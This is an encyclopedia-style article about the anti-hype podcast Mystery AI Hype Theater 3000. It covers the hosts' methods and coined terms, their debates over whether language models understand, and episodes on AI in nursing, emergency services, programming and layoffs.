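# Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000: Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's podcast against AI hype

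## How the show began and what happens in an episode

Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (MAIHT3k) is a livestream and podcast about exaggerated claims for artificial intelligence. In each episode, the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna read aloud a text that promotes AI or warns of its enormous powers, and criticize it in detail, with many jokes. They first went live on 31 August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reached episode 89 in November 2026.

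Bender is a professor at the University of Washington. In Justin Hendrix's interview *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype* (2023), she explained that her technical work concerns computer grammars for many languages and the computation of meaning. Around the start of 2017 she also began working on the social effects of language technology, and she combined the two interests by examining what people wrongly think language models (systems that predict text, the basis of chatbots) are doing. Hanna first studied social media and protest movements, then the data sets behind machine learning. By 2023 she was working on a history of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, from the point of view of the workers who labelled them. She used to work at Google, and according to 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)* she also lectures at Berkeley.

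Hanna's main job is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. Its projects give a fair idea of its politics. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, people who label and clean data for AI companies lead research into their own workplaces, according to the show notes for Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025). Hanna is also building a "Luddite Lab Resource Hub" with her colleague Sophie Song, a guest on *You Talked to Workers for This Labor Research... Right?* (2025). DAIR hosts Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 and helps pay for it.

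### From a group chat to a podcast

The name comes from *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, an American television comedy in which a man and his robot companions watch bad old films and talk over them. Hanna grew up watching it. Bender knew only the concept, and called it "MST2k" in the message that led to the podcast.

Bender and Hanna had worked together since 2020, two years before the show began. They knew each other from Twitter, and during the pandemic Bender joined a weekly Zoom meeting where Hanna and other researchers were writing about the data and tests behind machine learning. In 2023 the hosts said two papers had come out of those meetings, "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark", with Deb Raji as lead author, and "Data and its (dis)contents", led by Amandalynne Paullada. On the show's third-birthday episode in 2025, Bender said there were three but named the same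 two. She and Hanna first met in person in March 2025, after they had written a book together.

When the papers were done the meetings stopped, but a group chat carried on, mostly as a place to scoff at the worst things they came across. Accounts differ on who first thought of the television format. In the podcast's second-birthday newsletter, from 2024, the hosts credit Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher and friend. In April 2022 they had been discussing with her what to do about bad academic talks on YouTube, which are awkward to rebut in writing, and she suggested the *Mystery Science Theater* treatment. Bender told the story the same way in 2025. In the interview with Hendrix neither host mentions Mitchell, and the idea seems to come from Bender's message to the chat that August. The two versions are compatible if Mitchell had the idea in spring and Bender remembered it in summer. The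 account that credits Mitchell is fuller and probably more reliable.

"Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", a blog post by Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, prompted the August message. Bender had answered an earlier post of his in writing. The site that carried this one estimated that it would take an hour to read, and Bender had a day job, so she asked who wanted to join in, and Hanna said yes.

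The sound failed on the first stream, and Hanna had to download new software and learn it on air, which left only about forty minutes of the planned hour. In the recording, *"Can Machines Learn To Behave?" Part 1* (2022), the hosts compare what they are doing to a reaction video. Bender had read Agüera y Arcas's post, but Hanna had only skimmed it the night before. They went through it paragraph by paragraph. When they reached his claim that AI could now "model people's states of mind", Bender opened the paper he cited in support. Its researchers had asked people to label sentences from Korean diaries according to whether the writer took another person's perspective, and had then trained a model to reproduce the labels, which it did rather better than chance. Bender objected that sorting sentences is not modelling anyone's mind. Her objection to the citation is hard to fault, though it does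 not settle whether he could have found better evidence elsewhere.

By the end of the first stream, they had barely got past the opening of the post. Viewers were already asking for a series, and Bender, clearly pleased, read out a comment saying that it had been agony and they must do it again. They needed two more streams to finish the post. They brought in three guests for the fourth stream, on AI art, and continued the show after that.

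The show became a podcast in the summer of 2023. The hosts had noticed that some people were watching recordings of the streams, and they thought they could reach more people with audio. With DAIR's support, they hired Christie Taylor, a radio producer and a friend of Hanna's, who turned the old streams into podcast episodes. The hosts recorded new introductions for them, so episode 1 now opens with a polished welcome and then cuts to the middle of a sound check. Ozzy Llinas Goodman had taken over as producer by September 2025. The show still streams live on Twitch, and DAIR keeps the videos on PeerTube and directs readers to Buzzsprout for audio and transcripts.

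Bender and Hanna also write a newsletter with a regular third author, Decca Muldowney, a former investigative journalist who fact-checked their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. Some issues follow up on the show, while others cover separate topics. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026), Muldowney and Bender reviewed two Sundance festival films for which Bender had been interviewed, and warmly recommended one of them. Bender and Hanna also advertised a live show for 30 April 2026. Episode 89, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), covers Democratic politicians' interest in AI safety and a permitting bill that critics see as unduly favourable to data-centre companies. The hosts recorded it on 16 November and released it eight days later. The show has averaged about one episode every two and a half weeks for a little over four years.

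### An episode from start to finish

Episode 84, *Working 9 to Hype*, went out live on 10 August 2026 and follows the usual order. Hanna opens by welcoming listeners to a show "where we seek catharsis in this age of AI hype" and promises to find the worst of it and burst it with sharp needles. Bender adds that they have learned to "always read the footnotes", and that whenever they think they have reached the summit of "Bullshit Mountain" there is worse to come. This introduction hardly changes from one episode to the next, and Gebru also read it when she stood in as a host.

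The hosts then turn to the "hype artifact", their name for the text they are criticising, which Bender calls the main course. In this episode it was "From Hierarchy to Intelligence", an essay by Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha on the website of Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App. Block had recently dismissed about 4,000 people, 40 per cent of its staff. Dorsey and Botha start with the Roman army and argue that software can now keep an up-to-date picture of an entire business, so it can do the co-ordinating that managers used to do. The hosts take turns reading, skip the duller stretches and interrupt whenever something strikes them.

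Many of the interruptions are just jokes, but others are arguments. Dorsey and Botha write that people lie on surveys but that their payments are "the truth", an honest signal of their financial lives. Hanna replied that many people in some Black communities use Cash App because they have no bank account. Their payments therefore reflect the options open to them, including the app itself, as much as what they want. Bender complained that the essay treats the documents a job leaves behind as if they were the job.

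Reading live can lead to mistakes that an editor would catch in a written piece. The essay begins "At Sequoia", the name of a venture capital firm, and Bender guessed that Dorsey must be a venture capitalist who had forgotten which role he was writing in. The phrase probably came from his co-author, Botha, who had led Sequoia for years. The mistake is small and doesn't affect the argument.

The second item was an Ars Technica report on a lawsuit in which 26 employees accuse Meta of using internal AI tools to choose whom to lay off, which they say disadvantaged people with disabilities or on medical or family leave. Meta says that people made the decisions. Bender praised the reporter and agreed with Hanna that the item was not really hype. Listeners comment throughout in the Twitch chat, and the hosts read some of the comments aloud. Most of these are wordplay, but one listener described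 having to explain to a boss that a low "productivity score" came from using voice-to-text because of a disability.

The last part of the show is Fresh AI Hell, a quick run through recent items that the hosts find absurd or harmful. It began around the fourth or fifth episode. Hanna introduces it with an improvised sketch or song on a prompt from Bender, and one special episode consists entirely of these transitions. In this episode, Bender asked for slow 1960s psychedelia from the point of view of Block's corporate "intelligence", and Hanna sang a few bars of "Purple Haze" with "haze" changed to "brains". The items included mathematicians' complaints that OpenAI had published results without citing the recent work behind them, an AI tool for autism screening, and a Google data centre that would pave over protected wetland in Indiana. Another was a Forbes article that made AI look almost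 environmentally friendly compared with Netflix and Zoom. The hosts tried to find the study behind it on air, got only as far as an archive page, and moved on.

The hosts finish with a "palate cleanser" or two so as not to end in despair. In August these were a court ruling that the US government could not blame ChatGPT for its cancellation of humanities grants, and a count showing that more than 500 American towns and counties had banned new data centres. The sign-off, "Stay out of AI Hell, y'all," comes after the credits.

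Episode 84 had no guest, but many episodes do. The guest is usually someone who knows a field that the hosts do not, such as the sports journalist Shireen Ahmed on *Sports Are About Bodies, Not Bots* (2026). Bender has said that the hosts are not exactly interviewing guests, who come to help dissect the material. The format began as a response to bad videos, but the hosts mostly read texts. In the notes to *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), about a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted, they announce a "rare video artifact".

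Occasionally they skip the main segment and spend the whole hour on Fresh AI Hell, because they have more items than they can cover. *Fresh AI Hell, Wrapped* (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2025) reported that Bender's spreadsheet of links had 2,154 rows. Of these, 1,149 pointed to items from 2025, and the hosts had discussed 190 of those on air. The spreadsheet holds whatever the hosts and their listeners happen to notice, nearly all of it in English, and Bender kept it more carefully in 2025 than before, so it doesn't measure how much harm AI does. In one of these episodes, *Hotter Than (AI) Hell* (2026), they sorted more than thirty items into "regions" such as medicine and "fake people" and covered them in 55 minutes. That left under two minutes for each, enough for a headline and a joke but not for checking sources. Bender thinks these episodes are the most fun to make.

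### What the ridicule is for

The hosts call what they do "ridicule as praxis", meaning mockery as a form of political action. They also do it because it makes them feel better, as they say in the opening lines. At a book event in Seattle, the moderator, Anna Lauren Hoffmann, pointed out that the characters in *Mystery Science Theater* are forced to watch their films, and asked why Bender and Hanna do it by choice. Bender answered that they choose to make the podcast, but nobody can choose whether to live with the hype. The show is therefore also meant to give people company. In the 2024 newsletter, the hosts describe listeners who had felt alone in their doubts and found one another through the show, which they call perhaps their biggest joy.

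Bender and Hanna also hope to change minds. Bender compares hype to a virus that most people had never encountered in 2022, and the show to a vaccine. Speaking about children and chatbots, Hanna said that trolling works because kids know what is not cool. Some critics have told them to admit that the technology is impressive before criticising it. Hanna replied in 2023 that it already has legions of admirers and that the podcast doesn't exist to praise it. That is reasonable for a comedy show, but listeners who want to know what the systems do well will have to look elsewhere.

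On the first stream, both hosts also said they meant to criticize the text and not its author. They have not always done so. In episode 84, for example, Bender imagines Dorsey and Botha licking venture capitalists' ears.

On the third-birthday episode, Hanna said the show had been downloaded 250,000 times in three years, including 124,000 times in 2025. She attributed much of the growth to the book, and the recording of its launch was the most popular episode of 2025. The total averages about 4,000 downloads for each of the 63 episodes. These are the hosts' own numbers, and downloads are not the same as listeners, but they suggest a loyal audience of modest size. The hosts also say that teachers have put the show on syllabuses and that working groups on AI recommend it. Journalists seek them out, though some of the interest comes from friends. Hendrix, who interviewed them in 2023, later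 appeared as a guest.

There is less evidence that the show has influenced people in power. Bender told Hendrix she had heard through Hanna that listeners were sending episodes to decision-makers, but neither of them named a decision that changed as a result. The closest thing to a result involves "Sparks of AGI", a 2023 paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. It had cited a 1994 letter in support of *The Bell Curve*, a book notorious for its claims about race and IQ. Hanna said that the lead author got in touch after the criticism and that the citation was removed. Bender declined to credit the show because she had been making the same complaint on Twitter.

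## How the hosts read a text, and what their terms mean

Bender and Hanna joke as they read a text, but they tend to ask the same few questions about it. What exactly does the system do? Do the footnotes support the claims? Does the test measure what its makers think it does? Which words imply that a machine has a mind? Who profits if readers believe the claims?

In October 2023 they asked most of these questions about a magazine essay by Agüera y Arcas, whose blog post had started the show, and Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that chatbots like ChatGPT were already artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They listed things a single model can do, such as answering questions, summarising, explaining and making decisions. Bender and Hanna (2023), in *Rumors of Artificial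 General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, replied that most of these are the same task. The program takes in text and outputs a likely continuation, and people then read it as a summary or a decision.

They also borrowed the computational linguist David Schlangen's distinction between defining a task in words ("translate this") and defining it by a data set of inputs and expected outputs. The wording is vague, and readers fill the gap by imagining a system that does the job well. This is a good reason to be wary of lists of abilities. But the hosts' point about strings of text shows less than they suggest, because a legal opinion and a shopping list are both strings of text, however good or bad they are.

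The hosts also spent time on the footnotes. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that models could "in principle" handle any kind of sensing or movement, Bender called it "a citation to the future". Bender doesn't reject every claim. She found it plausible that a model could translate between two languages with no examples of that pair, by going through a third language, but she wouldn't use the result where accuracy mattered.

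The hosts also objected to words that imply a mind. The essay credited two programs, AlexNet and AlphaGo, with progress in "perception and judgment". Hanna pointed out that AlexNet sorts images, and Bender that AlphaGo plays a game. Bender said machines don't have judgment, following Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot in the 1960s and became a critic of the field. She also accused the essayists of "pretending" that language models don't learn by supervised learning, in which a program compares its guesses with the right answers. She is partly right, since a model does check its guess against the real next word. But the charge of pretending is unfair, because the field calls this "self-supervised" to indicate that the answers come from the text itself and nobody has to label anything.

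The hosts spend less time on the question about money in that episode. Hanna had raised it with Hendrix a few months earlier, describing faith in AI as an ideology that props up the huge investment in it.

### The Sparks paper

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's first link led to a paper that the hosts already knew well, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested an early version on problems in mathematics, programming, law and medicine, and on odder tasks, such as drawing a unicorn in a language meant for technical diagrams. They concluded that one could reasonably view the model as an early, incomplete AGI. The hosts took on the paper two weeks later in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), whose notes include advice to check the citations "for a good time".

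The paper took its definition of intelligence from the 1994 letter in support of *The Bell Curve*. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the letter, 52 researchers signed it, and a journal reprinted it as an editorial in 1997. The definition is bland, describing intelligence as a general mental ability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. But the letter also makes claims about differences in average IQ between racial groups.

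Bubeck and his colleagues dropped the quoted definition along with the citation. Their revised paper relies on an informal definition based on reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Hanna thought this change was far too small. She told Hendrix that they had cut the worst reference but kept the whole idea of studying intelligence through IQ, which she traces to eugenics.

The hosts' other questions also point to weaknesses in the paper. GPT-4 produced text, including code for pictures. OpenAI kept the training data secret even from Bubeck's team, so nobody outside the company could tell how closely the puzzles resembled it. The researchers chose the tests themselves and admitted that their approach was informal and subjective. They put "sparks" and "intelligence" in the title. Their employer had invested billions in OpenAI and was building GPT-4 into its own products.

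The footnote was embarrassing, but it had no bearing on whether GPT-4 could do the tasks, and removing it took little away from the paper. The secrecy of the training data is a much more serious problem because it affects what the results mean.

### Insults and descriptions

The hosts avoid saying "AI" where they can. In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) told students at Harvey Mudd College that the term is itself a kind of hype. It lumps together ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and so makes it harder to see how each one works.

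One of their substitutes for "AI" is "mathy math". The show was using it by April 2023, when the show notes listed an item under "More mathy math in policing". Hendrix's transcriber, apparently unfamiliar with the phrase, wrote it as "the Matthew Math". Bender used it again on the show in August 2026, when describing executives who talk "as though the mathy maths are actually replacing all these jobs". The term is a cheerful insult, but it lumps different technologies together just as "AI" does.

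A "text extruding machine", or in full a "synthetic text extruding machine", is a device that puts out text without anybody meaning anything by it. The term is also derisive, since people mostly extrude plastic and sausage meat. Bender told Hendrix in mid-2023 that she had started to describe a chatbot's output as "extruded", and by that October she was using the full phrase on air.

A "paper-shaped object" is a document that is laid out like a research paper but hasn't been through peer review. The Sparks paper fits because it went online without it. The term is insulting, but it is also a description, and you can check whether it applies. It isn't much of a guide to quality, because computer scientists post most of their work online before review. Bender does too, and Voices of VR lists a June 2026 preprint of hers, an encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence.

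The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong". He complained about critics who accept a company's predictions of enormous change but turn the promised benefits into dangers. In April 2023 the hosts applied the word to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. It is a serious analytical term, but it only applies if the company's claims are exaggerated, so it doesn't fit a warning about an ability that later appears.

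The most famous of these phrases is "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means randomly determined). It comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about other subjects, such as the energy that large models use, the prejudices in huge collections of web text, and readers' habit of trusting fluent prose. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, and she left the company after the dispute that followed. She says she was fired, and Google says she resigned. She founded DAIR a year later.

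The phrase "stochastic parrot" began as a description but soon became an insult, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to defuse it by tweeting "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender and Hanna still defend it. On 2 November 2026, their list of AI Hell included the news that Daron Acemoglu, an economist who has also doubted the industry's promises, rejects the "stochastic parrots" framing.

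### The octopus

The theory behind the parrot comes from "Climbing towards NLU", a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, another computational linguist. They start from the idea that language pairs form with meaning. Form is anything observable, such as marks, sounds or bytes. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, which is what people intend to communicate. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each join an expression e to an intent i that somebody could use e to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e back to i.

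Their next premise is that a language model trains only on E. Its training data contains vast numbers of expressions, and patterns in how they follow one another, but no intents. The last premise is that those patterns don't determine which intent goes with which expression. If all the premises are right, no amount of text will teach a model M.

They illustrate the argument with a story. Two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns how B tends to answer. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. The octopus manages small talk, and when A describes a newly invented coconut catapult, it gets by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear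 or a stick is, so it can't help.

The premise that a model sees only text is the easiest to attack. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data tied words to something else, such as pictures. Many current models do train on pictures, and developers also reward them when their code runs or their answers are correct. Bender mentions in her slides that companies tune chatbots to please human raters, but she also states there that a model learns only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next.

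Kenneth Li and colleagues challenged the last premise in 2022. They trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Inside the model they found a representation of the board, and when they altered it, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. The model had learned to represent the board from form alone. Bender and Koller could answer that an Othello position follows logically from the list of moves, while nothing about a real coconut follows from the word "coconut". That answer seems right about coconuts but is less convincing about mathematics, where the objects, like Othello positions, obey rules that people can write down.

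Bender and Hanna make a separate argument about tests in the benchmark paper they wrote with Deb Raji. They usually call it the Grover paper, after a children's book in which the Sesame Street character visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. He finds a door labelled "everything else", which leads to the outside world. Researchers had been treating high scores on a few popular data sets as progress towards general ability. Raji and her co-authors objected that any data set is a limited selection made for some purpose, so no score on it can measure ability at everything. They are right, but a limited test doesn't show that the ability is missing either, and the argument doesn't apply when a system solves a famous open problem instead of a benchmark.

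### Bender against Bubeck

Bender debated Bubeck, who had by then moved to OpenAI, on whether language models really understand at the Computer History Museum's *The Great Chatbot Debate* in Mountain View, California, on 25 March 2025. Eliza Strickland of the magazine IEEE Spectrum moderated.

According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that people understand one another through context and cues from the speaker as well as words, and that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its users make sense of it. She said that the claim that a chatbot understands is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence, with the training data made public. In her view, text that looks like reasoning shows only how closely a system models that data.

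Bubeck replied that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". He said that in a couple of years models had gone from school mathematics to problems that no person could solve alone. He agreed that benchmarks don't reveal understanding, and thought that you have to question a system at length to see how deep its understanding goes. He also suggested asking instead whether the chatbot had helped *you* understand something. By the end he was calling the models both parrot and spark. The museum's account mentions no audience vote.

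Bender was right to demand open data. Her last argument is weaker, because if all output only tests how well a model copies its training data, nothing a model writes could be evidence against her. Bubeck's standard was too easy to meet, since almost any system can pass if the observer decides.

### Three claims and a proof

Arguments like this one tend to conflate three claims: that language models don't understand, that their output is unreliable, and that they can't do hard intellectual work. The hosts clearly believe the first.

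They also hold that the output is unreliable. Bender told the Harvey Mudd students that when a chatbot gives a correct answer "this is just by chance", and that one that was right 95 per cent of the time might be more dangerous than one that was right half the time, presumably because people would stop checking it. But a system that is right 95 per cent of the time isn't right by chance in any ordinary sense. Her better argument doesn't depend on errors. Even a chatbot that was always right would be a bad way to look things up, she said, because people who receive "the answer" no longer refine their question or compare sources.

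The hosts are less clear about hard intellectual work. In 2023 Bender dismissed fluent text on many subjects as "general mimicry", and she told Hendrix that people who saw new abilities in chatbots were fooling themselves. In a passage of *The AI Con* that Voices of VR quotes, she and Hanna write that companies present their technology as able to do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". That comes very close to saying some work is beyond any machine. They don't list the tasks there, but before 2026 most people would surely have included proving a great theorem.

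Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced solutions, each costing under $2,000, to ten problems that, in its words, had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The hosts first responded on 3 August 2026 with a palate cleanser titled "Mathematicians clap back". A week later, Bender read from a *Scientific American* report in which mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct. She complained that "the actual solutions" combined recent work by people "without citation to that". Neither she nor Hanna suggested in that segment that the proofs were wrong, or that a model couldn't have found them.

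The complaint about credit is partly justified. Steve Miller of Yeshiva University, one of the mathematicians concerned, wrote in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that OpenAI "seriously underperforms" at scholarly citation. But Bender overstated the complaint. The flyingpenguin blog post *ThanksNOTgiving* points out that OpenAI's papers do cite the earlier work in the two disputed cases it examines, though the publicity left it out. Miller's narrower objection is that OpenAI cited his paper for a preliminary step and presented the paper's key argument as the model's own.

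In September the subject was credit again. The notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) list a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster "on OpenAI trying to take credit for his work" and Bender's debate with Bubeck. According to the blog post *A Modest Proposal*, Buckmaster had spent a year working on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and with help from AI. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him it had simply given its model the problem, with very little human input. He says it emerged during the same call, in which Bubeck took part, that a whole team had been working on it. If his account is accurate, OpenAI exaggerated how much its model did alone, and the show exists to catch that kind of exaggeration.

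On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's model, according to the announcement quoted in Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026, "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis"). Bender and Hanna had recorded their latest episode four days before the release.

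The proof settles the claim about hard intellectual work, at least for mathematics. Alpöge himself says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis"), which weakens the argument that he did the difficult part. The proof doesn't refute the claim about reliability. Nobody had to trust Claude, because Lean rejects a bad step whoever wrote it, and most of what people ask chatbots has no such checker.

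The proof doesn't show that Claude understands anything, either. But it is a problem for Bender and Koller's thought experiment, in which the octopus fails when it meets a new problem because it has learned only patterns, not meaning. If a model with no understanding can prove the Riemann hypothesis, we can infer little from its lack of understanding about what it will fail at, and "it's only a parrot" is no longer a reason to expect failure. The hosts could reply that developers now train models on feedback from checkers as well as on text. That would save Bender and Koller's argument, but the hosts would have to admit that it no longer covers the systems they make fun of on the show.

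The hosts could take a stronger position, and Bender was already moving towards it in August, when she recommended the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics. Futurism reported that more than 150 specialists had signed the declaration, which warned governments not to "believe the hype". The mathematician Peter Scholze endorsed it, saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding (quoted in the blog post *End of Civilization News*). DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue the point much more forcefully in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They call OpenAI's October release of 722 machine-written manuscripts, which claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, "industrial pollution". They argue that a theorem should be believed only after people have read, criticised and absorbed its proof, and that there aren't enough readers to do this.

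This is a better argument than the parrot argument because it doesn't depend on what machines can't do, but it doesn't quite fit the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even Bubeck had predicted in 2025 that people wouldn't accept a machine's mathematical breakthroughs until they could fully understand them, but Lean's community accepted this one within a day. Mathematicians had long published results that assume the hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption whether or not anyone fully understands the proof.

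## Claims about work and public services, and the book The AI Con

Most episodes are about things that a hospital, a city or an employer might buy. In these episodes the hosts care less about whether a machine understands anything than about what its sellers have tested and who has to cope when it goes wrong.

### Nurses at nine dollars an hour

In the July 2024 episode *Chatbots Aren't Nurses*, Bender and Hanna (2024) read out a Forbes article by Robert Pearl, a doctor who used to run the medical group at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente. Pearl was excited about Hippocratic AI, which was working with the chipmaker Nvidia on "agents" that talk to patients. By the company's own figures, the agents were 16 per cent better than nurses at identifying how a drug affects lab results, 24 per cent more accurate at detecting toxic doses of over-the-counter medicines, and 43 per cent better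 at spotting when such a medicine is dangerous for someone with a particular condition. They cost $9 an hour, while the median American nurse earned $39.05.

The guest, Michelle Mahon, had been a registered nurse for more than 25 years and was director of nursing practice at National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses. She said the comparison left out nearly everything nurses do. Software can already look up drug interactions, but it takes skill to know which items on a long list matter for a particular patient. Patients often don't know the right word for their problem, and a nurse can work out what they mean. Mahon also worried that a patient who starts bleeding at home the night before a procedure might mistake the realistic face on the hospital's website for a person. She said the Ascension hospital chain had recently lost its electronic records for about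 six weeks, and that patients would have been in serious trouble without skilled staff.

Bender noticed that Pearl went from three narrow tests to saying that the agents were designed to "make new diagnoses" and manage chronic disease, which the figures did not support. She was right, but the exaggeration seems to have been Pearl's, because Mahon found a statement on Hippocratic's website that the system was not safe enough for diagnosis. Bender also found the hourly price strange, since nobody pays for reference software by the hour. Hanna thought the whole sales pitch was the price, which presents a program as a very cheap employee.

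Mahon's point about the tests holds, even though a union official has an obvious interest in saying that nurses are irreplaceable. Hanna's argument was weaker. Hippocratic had recruited more than 1,100 nurses and 130 doctors to talk to its system and judge it, and Hanna asked them to "please stop scabbing", just after complaining that the evidence all came from the company. If nurses refuse to test these systems, there will be even less evidence, and it will come from people who know less about nursing.

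Pearl had also called reliable, affordable medical advice around the clock "likely, and even imminent". Bender replied, "Not possible, not likely, not imminent." In February 2026 the notes to the podcast's *A Bad Case of Hype-itis* said that "Dr. ChatGPT is here" and that it was even worse than Dr Google. Pearl was right that AI medical advice was coming, though the hosts can still say he was wrong to call it reliable.

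Mahon's remark that "nurse" is a protected title is also still relevant. Hippocratic's website carefully called its products "healthcare agents", while the press coverage called them nurses. In March 2026, Bender and Hanna's list included an item from a nurses' association headed "Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse".

### Emergency calls and sepsis alarms

The hosts returned to medicine on 29 June 2026 in "State of Emergency", this time without a guest. In the show notes, Bender and Hanna accuse AI boosters, their word for people who promise great benefits from AI, of wanting to "hand off emergency services to the bullshit generators". Their three main texts were a study that tested large language models on emergency care, a report that Seattle was using AI to help sort 911 medical calls and divert some, and the news that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved an early warning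 system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

"Bullshit generators" is a fair insult for a chatbot that makes up a dosage, but not for a sepsis alarm, which typically calculates a risk from a patient's temperature, blood pressure and lab results and doesn't need to write any text. Such alarms can still work badly. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked a sepsis model that the records company Epic had supplied to hundreds of hospitals. It missed two thirds of the cases, while raising alarms for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients.

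A year later, Roy Adams and colleagues reported better results for a different system at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours, patients were nearly a fifth less likely to die than when nobody did. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so some of the difference may come from which patients got quick attention. Still, the two results differ enough that each sepsis alarm should be judged on its own evidence. The hosts were at least right to consult the research paper behind the newly approved system.

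Seattle is a better target for criticism. In the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter, the show's writers called for openness about the system's use and the decisions behind it, and "ideally, the end of this contract". The demand for openness is hard to dispute, because someone having a heart attack can't choose another 911 service. Whether the city should end the contract depends on how often the system sends away people who need an ambulance, and how often human dispatchers make the same mistake. Residents can't judge that until the city publishes the figures.

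### Can AI write programs?

The notes to "Beware the 20x Engineer", which the hosts recorded on 11 May 2026, open with a claim they are clearly tired of hearing: "you can't deny that they're useful for programming!" According to the notes, the hosts take apart "the key myths" about AI and productivity in the technology industry.

The hosts again had no guest. Their texts included a report from the Budget Lab at Yale on how AI might affect the economy and government budgets, and "gstack", a set of instructions for AI coding tools by Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. They also read guidelines for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that someone had based on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's ideas. Under Fresh AI Hell they listed a claim by CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, that the productivity boom "isn't all hype". CircleCI has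 an interest in this claim, but it may still be true.

A year earlier the hosts would have had excellent evidence on their side. In 2025 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Their mistake fits Bender's long-standing claim that people who are impressed by chatbots are fooling themselves.

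But the programmers were using the tools of early 2025. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, November 2026) reports models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and on METR's coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

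So language models are useful for programming, and it is a mistake to call this a myth. How much they benefit an employer is harder to know. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and the model still fails half the time on tasks of that length, so somebody has to find the failures. Much of a programmer's job is also working out what the customer wants, which is hard to test.

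The hosts' complaints about the security and cost of AI programming are better than the complaint that it doesn't work. In an earlier episode with Susanna Cox, they called "vibe coding", in which people let a model write software without examining the code, "Four Security Nightmares in a Trenchcoat". In October 2026 they read a report that Amazon had found cases of AI causing runaway spending on its projects. Both complaints can be true even if the tools are useful, because a tool that quickly produces a lot of working code can also leave a company with many security holes and a large bill.

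### Layoffs at Block and Meta

The August episode about the payments company Block deals with jobs more directly. Bender and Hanna began it with a study that had found references to AI in nearly 10 per cent of layoff plans so far in 2026. Hanna said that companies were often rehiring the same people with lower pay and fewer benefits. This would be strong evidence for the hosts' view of layoffs, but neither gave a figure for how often it happens.

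In the essay Bender and Hanna read, Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha describe an "intelligence layer" that would detect when a restaurant was running short of cash and offer it a loan before the owner thought of asking. The system would create the loan without a product manager deciding to. Dorsey and Botha also write that people should keep making the ethical decisions. Bender asked whether lending to somebody in trouble wasn't an ethical decision. Hanna thought the real purpose was control, through a system that gives the orders so that no manager has to answer for them.

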